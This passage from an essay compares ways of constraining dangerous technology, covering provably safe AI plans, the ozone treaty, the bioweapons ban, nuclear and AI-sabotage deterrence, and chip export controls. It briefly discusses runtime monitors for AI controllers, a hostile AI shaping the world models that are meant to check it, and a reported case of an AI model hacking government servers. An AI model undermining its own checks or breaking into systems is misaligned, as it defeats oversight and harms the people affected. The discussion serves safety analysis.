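David Dalrymple, a researcher who goes by davidad, wants to bring some of the certainty of proof checking to plans that affect the physical world. He set out the idea with Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). People, probably with AI help, would write a world model, which is a mathematical description of how actions affect the world. They would also write a specification of which outcomes are acceptable. An AI would then produce a plan together with a proof that, according to the model, the chance of an unacceptable outcome is below some limit:

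P(harm | plan, model) ≤ ε

A simple program would check the proof. People would only need to understand the model and the specification, so the plan itself could be as hard to understand as a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture.

For an AI that controls a dam's floodgates, the world model would describe how rain, rivers and the position of the gates affect the water level. The specification might require the chance of water going over the top of the dam to stay below one in a million per year. Engineers could then use a controller that none of them understood, provided its proof passed.

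But a proof's guarantee covers only what is in the model. Engineers at the Vajont dam in northern Italy worried that a mountainside would slide into the reservoir, so they had researchers simulate the slide by pouring gravel into a scale model. The tests suggested that the reservoir was safe with the water 700 metres above sea level. In October 1963, with the water at about that height, a landslide much larger and faster than the simulated ones sent a wave over the dam and killed about 2,000 people. A perfect proof based on the scale model would have reached the same wrong conclusion.

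Andrew Dickson made a general version of this objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argued that proofs are about symbols, and that nobody has a model of the physical world detailed enough to support strong guarantees about what a powerful AI might do to it.

Davidad's approach partly addresses this in two ways. The proof can cover a range of models instead of a single best guess, so that the guarantee holds if any of them is right. And while the system runs, a monitor can compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to a simple backup controller when they diverge. At a dam, both measures would help if the trouble developed slowly enough. But they would help little if every model in the range left out the same thing, which a hostile AI that helped write the models could try to arrange.

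The model is harder to write for some plans than for others. For a swarm of nanomachines, it would have to cover weather, living cells and everything else the machines might touch. A monitor that detected a mistake would also need a way to call the machines back.

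## Two simple bans: the Montreal Protocol and the Biological Weapons Convention

The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 agreement to stop making chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is probably the best example of a short legal rule that changed the physical state of the whole planet. Governments can amend a treaty when they find a mistake in it, which is much easier than recalling a swarm of machines, and they have amended the Protocol five times. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is just as easy to read, but the Soviet Union helped write it, signed it, and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

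### How CFCs destroy ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of two. A thin layer of it, mostly 15 to 30 kilometres up, absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are artificial gases that don't burn, aren't poisonous and hardly react with anything, so manufacturers once used them in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Because CFCs are so unreactive, nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, and they eventually drift up to the ozone layer.

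There, strong ultraviolet light knocks chlorine atoms off them. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out what would happen next:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, then loses it to a free oxygen atom, which leaves the chlorine unchanged. It can repeat this, so a single chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before it becomes bound in a harmless compound.

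Ozone loss is much worse over Antarctica. As the US weather and oceans agency NOAA (2026) explains, a ring of winds called the polar vortex traps very cold air there, and clouds form in that air. Reactions on the cloud particles release chlorine that would otherwise stay bound in other compounds. In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third. When governments signed the protocol in September 1987, researchers were still flying aircraft into this "ozone hole" to find out what caused it. The negotiators relied mainly on the simpler chemistry from 1974.

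### The rule and the trade ban

The 1987 version required rich countries to freeze their use of the main CFCs and then halve it by the end of the 1990s. That would not have been enough, because chlorine would have kept building up in the atmosphere. Governments soon tightened the schedule. Under the amended text of *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), rich countries had to cut their use to 25% of the 1986 level from 1994 and to zero from 1996, except for uses the members agreed were essential. Developing countries had until 2010.

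The protocol defines a country's use, or "consumption", with a sum that a clerk can do:

consumption = production + imports − exports

Governments therefore don't have to count refrigerators or spray cans. They need records from a small number of chemical plants and from customs offices.

Under a plain ban, each government would have preferred to leave the work to others, because the ozone layer protects every country, including those that do nothing to save it. Factories could also have moved to countries that had not signed. The negotiators dealt with both problems by restricting trade with non-members. The original rules, set out in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4*, required members to ban imports of CFCs from non-members within a year of the protocol taking effect, and later to ban imports of listed products that contained them. A non-member could escape the bans by meeting the same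 limits as members and submitting data to prove it.

Some simple algebra shows why this made joining pay. Suppose giving up CFCs would cost a country c, and losing all its foreign trade in the banned goods would cost it T. If members account for a share s of that trade, staying outside costs sT. Joining is then cheaper when

s > c / T

If c is $30 million and T is $100 million, the country should join once members account for more than 30% of the trade. Each new member raises s for everyone still outside. The protocol could not take effect until countries with at least two-thirds of the world's consumption had ratified it, so outsiders faced a large bloc from the start. Like the Swedish drivers in 1967, governments then had a selfish reason to do what everyone else was doing. The method only works if outsiders need to trade with members, as they might for advanced AI chips.

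Poorer countries still had a fair complaint, since rich ones had caused most of the damage. In 1990 the members set up a fund to pay for new equipment and training, and China and India joined the protocol within two years. In November 2026 governments agreed on $695 million for the fund for 2027 to 2029, including $335 million left over from earlier years, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that runs the protocol.

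All 198 possible members have now joined the Montreal Protocol, and the head of its secretariat, Meg Seki, said in November that they had phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. The ozone layer recovers slowly because the CFCs already in the air last for decades. The UN's 2022 scientific assessment projected a return to 1980 levels by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*.

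### The missing tonnes of CFC-11

The best test of the protocol came when somebody broke it. CFC-11 is a gas used to make the bubbles in insulating foam. Countries had reported almost no production of it since 2006, and its concentration in the air should have been falling faster each year as old foam and refrigerators had less of it left to leak.

In 2018 Stephen Montzka, a chemist at NOAA, and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the decline had instead slowed by about half after 2012. Scientists can work out emissions from such measurements because they know roughly how quickly sunlight destroys the gas. If M is the total amount in the atmosphere and τ is the average time a molecule survives, then

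emissions = change in M per year + M / τ

Suppose the air holds 5.5 million tonnes of CFC-11 and a molecule lasts 55 years on average. Sunlight then destroys about 100,000 tonnes a year. If the total falls by only 35,000 tonnes, new emissions must have replaced the other 65,000. Using real data and more careful models, Montzka's team found that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000. Leaks from old equipment could not easily explain this increase of a quarter.

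The source couldn't be identified from the global figure, although the pattern of the measurements pointed to eastern Asia. In 2019 Matthew Rigby, of the University of Bristol, and colleagues studied measurements from monitoring stations on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma. CFC-11 levels there jumped when the wind had come from certain places. By running weather models backwards, the team traced an increase in emissions of about 7,000 tonnes a year, give or take 3,000, to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces. This was at least 40% to 60% of the global rise. The rest may have come from places too far from any station to be detected.

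Meanwhile, investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had found Chinese foam makers who admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper. The Chinese government inspected factories, closed some and prosecuted offenders. Global emissions fell from roughly 70,000 tonnes in 2018 to about 52,000 in 2019, and by then eastern China's had returned to their earlier level.

The protocol's members took about five years to catch a violation that nobody had reported, and they might do worse next time. *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (Arete News, 2026) reports a WMO warning that the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery is disappearing. At their November meeting, governments discussed new monitoring stations in regions that have few, but could not agree on the arrangements. They also discussed HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse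 gas that the protocol covers. Scientists measure more of it in the air than countries' reports can account for, and they have not fully explained the gap.

### A simple lever and a great deal of work

"Stop making CFCs" is a short rule, but a great many people had to work out why it was necessary and how to do without CFCs. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) draws on hundreds of experts, and its executive summary alone is 55 pages long. A separate panel with several committees advises governments on technology and costs. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) describes the panel's experts briefing delegates on the finances and practicalities of the remaining phase-outs. Engineers had to replace CFCs in refrigerators, insulating foam, circuit-board cleaning and asthma inhalers, and each use needed a different solution.

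No single person has ever held all of this in mind. Does that make the plan opaque?

The Montreal Protocol resembles the drawings for an office tower, where each inspector can check a few sheets. An atmospheric chemist can check the claims about polar clouds without knowing how to seal a refrigerator compressor. But in 1987 nobody yet had a good substitute for every use of the ozone-depleting chemicals, so governments approved a plan that depended on discoveries people had not made. This supports Yudkowsky's side, because it is close to the situation he describes, in which a plan relies on facts that its checkers don't know.

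The gaps in the Montreal Protocol were tolerable because the missing parts could fail separately and governments had time to respond. If no substitute for CFCs in inhalers was ready, the members could grant an exemption, as they did for years. A bad refrigerant would fail in one firm's laboratory before it reached anyone's kitchen. The designers of a nanomachine swarm would not have the same chance to fill in missing parts later.

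The Montreal Protocol did create a new problem, because many firms replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm ozone but warm the climate. In 2016, governments adopted an amendment in Kigali to cut HFCs too.

A less familiar mistake is in the definition of "production", which leaves out chemicals that factories use up in making other chemicals. The drafters thought this exemption for "feedstocks" would hardly matter because, according to Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), they assumed that only 0.5% of the feedstock would escape and that production would decline. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports from the same study that feedstock use instead grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024, and that about 3.6% now escapes. Emissions are therefore about 19 times what they would have been with constant use and the assumed leakage. The study estimates that emissions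 at this rate could delay ozone recovery at middle latitudes by about seven years.

The feedstock exemption was simple enough for anyone to read and for specialists to understand, but the specialists still got a number wrong. The main prediction still holds, because a seven-year delay is small in a recovery that takes most of a century.

The yearly ozone hole is much harder to predict than the trend. The 2025 hole was among the five weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026). NOAA ranked the 2026 hole the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring, because the polar vortex was unusually strong. Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research, estimated that it would have been one to two million square miles larger with the chlorine levels of 2000. Judging the treaty by a single year's hole could easily lead to the wrong conclusion.

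The Montreal ban itself does well on the four questions. People can follow the steps. Scientists knew the basic principle by 1974, though they explained the Antarctic ozone hole only later. They predicted the main effect correctly, with some mistakes about timing and side effects. It is hard to see how anyone could have hidden a serious harm in an order to stop producing certain listed chemicals, though a careless or dishonest drafter could weaken it with an exemption.

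The answers would be less reassuring if we counted the entire replacement of CFCs across the world's industries as the plan. People could follow it only in pieces, and some of its side effects surprised them. I would not call it opaque in the way the nanomachines are, since people designed each piece and others could test it. If a single AI had supplied all the substitutes at once, someone would have to ask the fourth question about each one.

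### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention has fifteen short articles. In the first, each member promises never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents or toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification, or weapons designed to deliver them. Members had to destroy any stocks they held or divert them to peaceful uses.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union, as a permanent member, could veto any action against itself. The American government accepted this partly because it placed little value on the weapons. President Richard Nixon had already ended the US programme in 1969, and the country had nuclear weapons to deter attacks.

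Soviet leaders drew a different conclusion, and within about two years of signing the convention they set up Biopreparat, which made vaccines and other medical products and also served as cover for weapons work. The whole Soviet programme came to employ tens of thousands of people, who worked on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy director, later said that one plant, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, could have made 300 tonnes of anthrax in a wartime mobilisation.

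Other governments got one very good clue in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence agencies suspected a leak, but some outside scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible, and nobody could go and check. After the Soviet Union collapsed, a team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson was finally able to map where the victims had been, and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the facility.

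Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992, about twenty years after the signing. Alibek said he had believed the Americans were cheating too, until he toured their old facilities in 1991 and found no weapons programme.

### Why one ban held better

The most obvious difference is how easily outsiders could detect cheating. CFC-11 spreads through the whole atmosphere and stays there for decades, so people can measure a secret factory's emissions from another continent. A culture of anthrax can stay inside a sealed tank that may look just like one for making vaccines. Inspectors would have helped, but probably less than at a CFC plant, because they would often have had to judge what the equipment was for. Governments spent years negotiating an inspection system until the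 United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would miss cheats and expose commercial secrets.

Enforcement was a problem as well as detection. Even if there had been solid proof about Sverdlovsk, the Soviet Union could have blocked action in the Security Council. The Soviet government was itself the cheat, whereas the CFC-11 cheats were private firms breaking Chinese law, and the Chinese government had good reasons to stop them.

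The gains from cheating were also very different. A foam maker who used CFC-11 saved some money on each batch. A state that secretly kept biological weapons might gain an advantage in war, especially if its rivals had given theirs up. Industry could also usually find an affordable substitute for CFCs. Nuclear weapons were arguably a substitute for biological ones, and this seems to have helped persuade Nixon to renounce biological weapons. But the Soviet Union built biological weapons even though it had thousands of nuclear ones.

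The two bans also differed in the number of potential producers. A few dozen companies made nearly all the world's CFCs, in large plants that governments already knew about. Many more laboratories could grow dangerous bacteria, and the knowledge and equipment had ordinary medical uses. This difference matters more for judging how well the convention could stop a small group today than for explaining the Soviet breach, which involved a huge state programme.

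We can't tell from two treaties how much each of these differences contributed, because they all favor the same treaty. The convention has still had some value. Nearly every country has joined it, no government openly defends having biological weapons, and some might have built them without the convention. But it did not stop one of its three depositary governments from building them.

People could follow the convention's steps, and they understood the principle that weapons nobody possesses cannot be used. The text did not conceal a harm either. The Soviet Union hid its breach of the convention, but any careful reader in 1972 could see that there was no way to detect a breach. The third question is harder to answer, because the drafters could predict what would happen if everyone complied, but not that the Soviet Union would respond by expanding its programme. A strict checker might fail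 the convention for that, but the missing knowledge was about Soviet intentions, and a longer or cleverer text would not have supplied it. A plan can fail even when people understand it, so whether people can understand it and whether it is likely to succeed need separate tests.

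## Deterrent threats: nuclear weapons and sabotage of AI projects

Deterrence relies mainly on fear, which the Biological Weapons Convention gave a cheating government little reason to feel. To deter a rival, a government says what it will do if the rival takes some forbidden step, and if the threat succeeds, it never has to act. The threat "If you attack us, we will destroy your cities" is nine words long. Many strategists think it has kept the nuclear powers from fighting a major war with one another since 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, although we can't know what would have happened without it. As with Sweden's order to drive on the right, the leverage looks smaller if we count the preparation, which here includes tens of thousands of warheads.

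### How a threat deters

In the simplest model, a threat deters when

p × C > G

Here G is what the target would gain by defying the threat, C is the harm it would suffer if the threatener acted, and p is the target's estimate of the chance that the threatener would act.

Suppose a government wants to seize a disputed island that it values at $10 billion, and the island's owner threatens a war that would cost the invader $500 billion. The invader should back down if it thinks the chance of war is above 2%, because its expected loss would then exceed the island's value. If it thinks the chance is only 1%, its expected loss is $5 billion, so it takes the island.

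The owner could instead threaten a nuclear attack that would do $50 trillion of damage, a hundred times as much. Few governments would start a nuclear war over an island, so the invader might put the chance of an attack at one in 10,000. The invader's expected loss is then $5 billion again, and the bigger threat fails. Doubling p in the formula helps as much as doubling C, but raising C often lowers p, because a bigger attack usually harms the threatener more too.

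The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, that a threat can work even if carrying it out would badly hurt the threatener, provided the target believes it. For example, pedestrians stop lorries by stepping out in front of them. Another passage from the book, which Isegoria's *Nations have been known to bluff* (2026) quotes, compares California with France. Nobody doubted that American troops would defend California, but Schelling had heard French people doubt that the same troops, with the same weapons, would defend France.

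One of Schelling's solutions was to threaten a risk of disaster instead of certain disaster, which he called a "threat that leaves something to chance". History News Network's *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance* retells his example of two climbers who are roped together and quarrelling beside a crevasse. Neither can believably threaten to jump, because both would die. But one can move closer to the edge, where either might slip, and the other may give in before that happens. War Room (2026), a US Army War College publication, traces the idea to a paper Schelling wrote in 1959 and recommends it for deterring China.

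The target also has to believe that it will be safer if it obeys. If the invader expects a 5% chance of war whether or not it takes the island, it may as well invade. So p should be how much defiance raises the chance of harm, and a threat has to come with a promise not to harm the target if it obeys.

### A doomsday machine that nobody has heard of

In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviet Union has built a machine that will automatically cover the world in lethal fallout if anyone drops a nuclear bomb on the country. Nobody can switch it off. The American president learns of it only when his own bombers are on their way, because the Soviet leader was waiting to announce it the following Monday. Strangelove, the president's scientific adviser, complains that a secret doomsday machine is pointless. In the formula, C could hardly be larger and retaliation is certain,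 but p is zero because the Americans don't know the machine exists.

The Soviet Union later built a less extreme system, known as Perimeter or the "dead hand", to send a launch order even if an attack had killed the country's leaders. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites it as a precedent for automating launch decisions. Soviet leaders kept the system secret, so it can't have done much to deter the Americans. But it may have given Soviet leaders less reason to launch in a hurry when an alarm went off, because they could be sure of retaliation even if they were killed.

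Deterrence is hard to reconcile with the view that powerful acts must be incomprehensible. A swarm of nanomachines could melt a chip whether or not its owner understood what was happening, but a threat deters only people who understand it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty from MIRI staff, spells out its threat of force partly for this reason.

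The target of a threat only has to understand what it must not do, what will happen if it does it, and why the threatener would follow through. It does not have to understand the weapon, which can be as hard to understand as the nanomachines. A government that had seen a device work once could fear it even if an AI had designed it and no human could explain it.

### The false alarm of 1983

A threat that everyone understands can still have unpredictable effects, because those effects depend on other people's judgement and on their attack-warning systems.

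Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow that received signals from the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites. A siren sounded, and the screen indicated that the United States had launched a missile, then four more within minutes. Tensions were already high because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, killing all 269 people on board, and NATO was about to deploy missiles in West Germany that could reach Soviet territory in around ten minutes.

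Petrov had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He thought an American first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, not five. He also distrusted the new satellites. Radar operators had seen nothing, although any missiles would still have been out of their range. He reported a false alarm, but later said he had been far from certain. He found out he was right only when no missiles arrived. Investigators concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflecting off high clouds for the flames of rocket engines.

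Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and his superiors might well have waited for radar confirmation, so we can't say that reporting an attack would have led to war. But the outcome depended on the angle of the sun and one officer's opinion of new equipment, and nobody could have predicted either by studying the doctrine of deterrence.

For the climbers, a small risk of disaster may be enough to win one quarrel, but the total risk grows with each repetition, as it does with Dewey's risky AI projects. A government that relies on such threats has to create some of the danger it hopes to avoid.

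A child can understand the steps of nuclear deterrence and the principles behind it, but people in 1949 could not have known that it would succeed, as it has so far. That makes it an opaque plan by the definition used here. This supports part of Yudkowsky's argument, that people can read a whole plan and still not know what it will do in a world they only partly understand. It does not support the idea that such a plan has to come from a superhuman mind.

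The fourth question is harder because, although the satellites' fault was an accident, an enemy could plant a similar one that officers might not find before an alarm. *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War* (Panda, 2026) revives an old worry about "catalytic" wars, in which a third party provokes two nuclear states into fighting each other. Strategists have usually imagined the third party as a smaller state or a terrorist group, but Panda thinks an AI could soon play that role.

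### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed using threats to stop any one country from dominating the world with AI. They called the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's Mutual Assured Destruction. Dan Hendrycks runs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

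The reasoning starts from how a rival's superintelligence would look to a government that didn't have one. If the rival kept control of it, the rival could disarm or conquer everyone else. If the rival lost control, everyone might die. Either way the government would be in danger, so it would try to stop the project first. It could go up a ladder of increasingly serious measures:

1. Spy on the project to find out how far along it is.
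2. Sabotage it secretly, for example by damaging a training run.
3. Attack its data centres or power supply openly with computer code.
4. Destroy the data centres with missiles or bombs.
5. Threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI.

If every major power knows the others will do this, none should think a solo attempt is worthwhile. Hendrycks and colleagues think governments would end up in such a standoff anyway, and want to make it safer. They suggest governments agree on what each rung of the escalation ladder means, build data centres far from cities, and open them to inspection.

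For Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) to work, governments have to see each other's projects, know which kinds of work would provoke an attack, and be able to reach the targets. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), MIRI breaks these requirements into seven conditions and doubts that MAIM meets them. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, list seven features that made nuclear deterrence reliable. They think MAIM lacks four of them, including clear red lines and visible attacks, and may lack the other three.

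Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja answered the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (September 2025). They argue that some of these comparisons miss the point because nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation, whereas MAIM relies on acting first. A government that plans to disable a project before it succeeds doesn't need weapons that can survive the project's attack.

That answers some of the objections but makes false alarms harder to handle. The Soviet Union could wait for radar confirmation because it would still have had submarines and missiles to retaliate with if Petrov had wrongly dismissed the alarm. A government that waits too long under MAIM may lose its only chance to act. But a mistaken cyberattack on a training run would do far less damage than a mistaken nuclear launch.

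### Drawing the line

The clearest red line in "Superintelligence Strategy" is an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AIs do AI research without human help. Wildeford and Delaney object that a country can approach this in steps, each too small to justify an attack. Anthropic's growing use of AI for its own research during 2026 suggests how that might look, since China would have had no obvious month in which to act as the share of research done by AI rose.

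MIRI adds that a line drawn at the start of a recursion may be too close to the danger. Some people expect a recursion to produce superintelligence in days or weeks, before a rival could notice and respond. Moving the line back to AIs that could start a recursion doesn't help much, because a model that is good at ordinary programming is probably good at AI research too, and its developers can improve it further after training.

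Hendrycks and Khoja expect a recursion, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, to take months or years. They also argue that deterrence can work without exact lines. American generals have suggested that the country might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They haven't said how devastating it would have to be, and no enemy has tested the threat. Judges likewise enforce laws that require people to behave "reasonably", without an exact definition of the word. If all other communication fails, Hendrycks and Khoja argue, a state can use a small act of sabotage to warn a rival that it has gone too far.

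Vague lines can work if the target believes that each further step raises its risk. The argument about small acts of sabotage is weaker, because it depends on the target recognising them. Elsewhere in the same reply, Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM works even if nobody can trace an attack. Fear of anonymous sabotage could discourage a project, but an attack that passes for an accident gives no warning, as with the secret doomsday machine. Engineers whose training run fails for no clear reason may blame a software bug and start again.

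The reverse mistake is also possible. The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026) recounts that during Xi Jinping's September visit to Washington, news broke that an OpenAI model had hacked into Australian government servers. If an escaped AI broke into a Chinese data centre, officials in Beijing could easily mistake it for the first step on the escalation ladder.

### Seeing the project

To know when to act, a government must know what its rival is building. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, doubts that spies could find this out in time. Spies can count chips and data centres, but better methods can matter as much as more equipment. In January 2025, for example, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials and AI developers with a strong model that had cost relatively little to build. A country could also buy many chips for a harmless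 purpose, such as a national cloud computing service.

False alarms could be common even if intelligence agencies were good at spotting real threats. Suppose one large AI project in fifty is a real bid for dominance, and that agencies recognise 90% of real bids but wrongly accuse 5% of ordinary projects. Out of 1,000 projects, they would correctly identify 18 of the 20 real bids and accuse 49 innocent projects, so only about 27% of their warnings would be right.

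Each side would also know that the other might act on a false alarm. Arnold describes the resulting temptation to reason that if they think we are close they will attack, so we should attack first. Schelling (1980) devotes a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, to this "reciprocal fear of surprise attack". Two countries can fall into a war that neither wants because each expects the other to anticipate an attack and strike first.

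Inspections would reduce the uncertainty, and Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade governments to allow them. MIRI thinks this is circular, since a government can't credibly threaten to punish something it needs inspections to detect. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that rivals would probably prefer being able to see each other's projects to an uncontrolled race. They also point out that governments can learn something by spying, since AI companies' security is poor and intelligence agencies already monitor foreign technology.

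### Stopping the project

Hendrycks and Khoja think AI projects are easy targets for now. Leading projects need billions of dollars of equipment in data centres so large and hot that they are hard to hide underground, and the supply chains for the best chips are fragile. Protecting all of this would take time and money that a company in a race would rather spend on AI.

The critics think an attack would only slow a project down. Developers save copies of a model during training, so they can go back to one saved before the sabotage. MIRI notes that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have. In the strategy games the essay's author had seen, both countries sabotaged each other's AI projects, but neither halted one. Mazarr, of RAND, a research organisation that advises the US government, argues in *Promoting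 Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of relevant targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

Delay is a poor deterrent when the prize is huge. Suppose a project costs K and is worth V if it succeeds, and that sabotage stops it with probability q. A government that cares only about the average result will give up when

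(1 − q) × V < K

If the prize is worth a hundred times the cost of trying, sabotage has to work more than 99% of the time to deter a government. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) makes the same point without numbers. It argues that a government loses about as much by halting its own project as by having a rival destroy it, so it might as well try.

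The attacker can lower the required success rate by threatening something besides the project. If each successful attack also did harm worth as much as the prize, a success rate of about 50% would be enough. Strategists call this deterrence by punishment, as opposed to deterrence by denial, which only makes the forbidden act likely to fail. Punishment is more likely than denial to lead to war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if developers learn to protect their systems against cyberattacks, only missiles will be left to threaten them with.

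Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a government determined to go ahead, because that government would have to divert money from research to defence and might choose slower and safer methods if those were less likely to provoke an attack. They also doubt that any government would continue at all costs.

It is also unclear whether anyone would carry out the more serious threats. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the US said in its 2018 nuclear strategy that it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might prefer to risk American dominance rather than launch one. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

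Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, later estimated the probability of each step in the argument, assuming the United States is in the lead. He gave a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he thought there was a 60% chance that China's attacks would delay American AI by at least six months. Given both, he put the chance that the United States would back down at 60%. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three happen. The estimates are one person's guesses, but the result is far from negligible for a plan that many people find outlandish.

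Even if MAIM succeeded, it would not end the acute risk period by itself. It is meant to stop one country from racing ahead of the others, and Hendrycks and Khoja hope it will hold for some years, until governments can replace it with something easier to verify. A standoff between great powers also does little about a small developer that nobody is watching.

The doctrine is as easy to understand as nuclear deterrence, and its main effects are at least as hard to predict. It carries a greater risk of hidden harms, because governments would keep their methods of sabotage secret even from most of their own officials. Delaney suggests that China could hide malicious code in American AI systems, or merely claim to have done so, to make the United States stop trusting them. A careless change of this kind might make a powerful AI dangerous instead of useless, and outside checkers could not look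 for it beforehand.

### What governments have done since 2025

No government appears to have adopted MAIM as a public doctrine, though secret sabotage could be under way. Mazarr finds that neither superpower seems to think in these terms. American officials assume that they are ahead and can stay there, while Chinese experts mostly see a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Rendall and colleagues report that President Trump declared in September 2026, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", but they don't think China is yet set on racing to superintelligence. Gunitsky (2026), in *We're all going to die?*, reports that China's state security minister wrote that month of serious risks to Chinese infrastructure from American AI. The minister's complaint didn't specify what American companies must not build.

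Several researchers propose nearly the opposite. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, suggest making the American AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack, so that a rival gains little from trying. Mazarr would add a formal promise by each country not to attack the other's AI projects. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could convince rivals that it won't use AI to dominate them. Schelling's threats need the same promise, but here it would be made without a threat. Dispersed, well-protected data centres would also be harder to stop, however, if one were about to produce a dangerous superintelligence.

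MIRI would keep the threats but suggests drawing the line much earlier, at the factories that make advanced chips or at large concentrations of computing power. A rival can monitor these without having to judge how capable the latest AI is.

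## Export controls on chips and the machines that make them

MIRI suggests drawing the line at chip factories partly because few companies can manufacture advanced chips. Since 2022, the US government has relied on the same fact to restrict China's access to the best AI chips and the machines that make them. Exporting either to China requires a licence, which the government can refuse. Unlike a treaty, these export controls don't need China's agreement, and they don't require anyone to attack a data centre.

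### How an AI chip is made

Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, doesn't own a chip factory. Its engineers design each chip with specialised software, much of it from the American companies Synopsys and Cadence, and send the design to TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC makes nearly all of the world's most advanced AI chips.

TSMC's factories use light to print circuits onto silicon, a process called lithography. The finest circuits need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that can print with it. Inside each machine, a laser hits about 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second to produce the light, and mirrors from the German company Zeiss focus it. One machine costs around $200 million.

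A fast processor is of little use if it spends most of its time waiting for data. High-bandwidth memory shortens the wait by placing stacks of memory chips right beside the processor. Three companies make almost all of it: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States.

Anyone who wants thousands of top AI chips therefore depends on about ten companies, all of them in the United States or in places that rely on it for defence. A point in a supply chain that everyone depends on and few control is called a chokepoint. Nobody planned these chokepoints, and they already existed when a government found a use for them.

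In *Weaponized Interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) explained why such points give governments power. Trade and finance run through networks that tend to develop a few central hubs. A government with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or shut an enemy out (the "chokepoint effect"). For example, most of the world's banks send payment instructions through SWIFT, a network based in Belgium. After 2001, American officials searched its records for terrorists' money, and in 2012 SWIFT cut off Iranian banks under American and European pressure.

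A few pages of American regulation can limit what a factory in Taiwan makes for a customer in Shanghai. American law covers some chips made in foreign factories that use American software or equipment, and TSMC uses both. If a Chinese company asks TSMC to make a forbidden chip, TSMC has to refuse or risk losing the tools, spare parts and software it needs to run its factories. ASML's machines also contain American parts, and American officials persuaded the Dutch government not to let it sell EUV machines to China.

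### The American controls since 2022

In October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring a licence to sell China any chip that exceeded limits on both its speed and how fast it could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia soon designed versions that exchanged data more slowly, and sold them legally to Chinese companies until officials rewrote the rule a year later. DeepSeek used about 2,000 of these chips to train the model behind its surprising January 2025 release.

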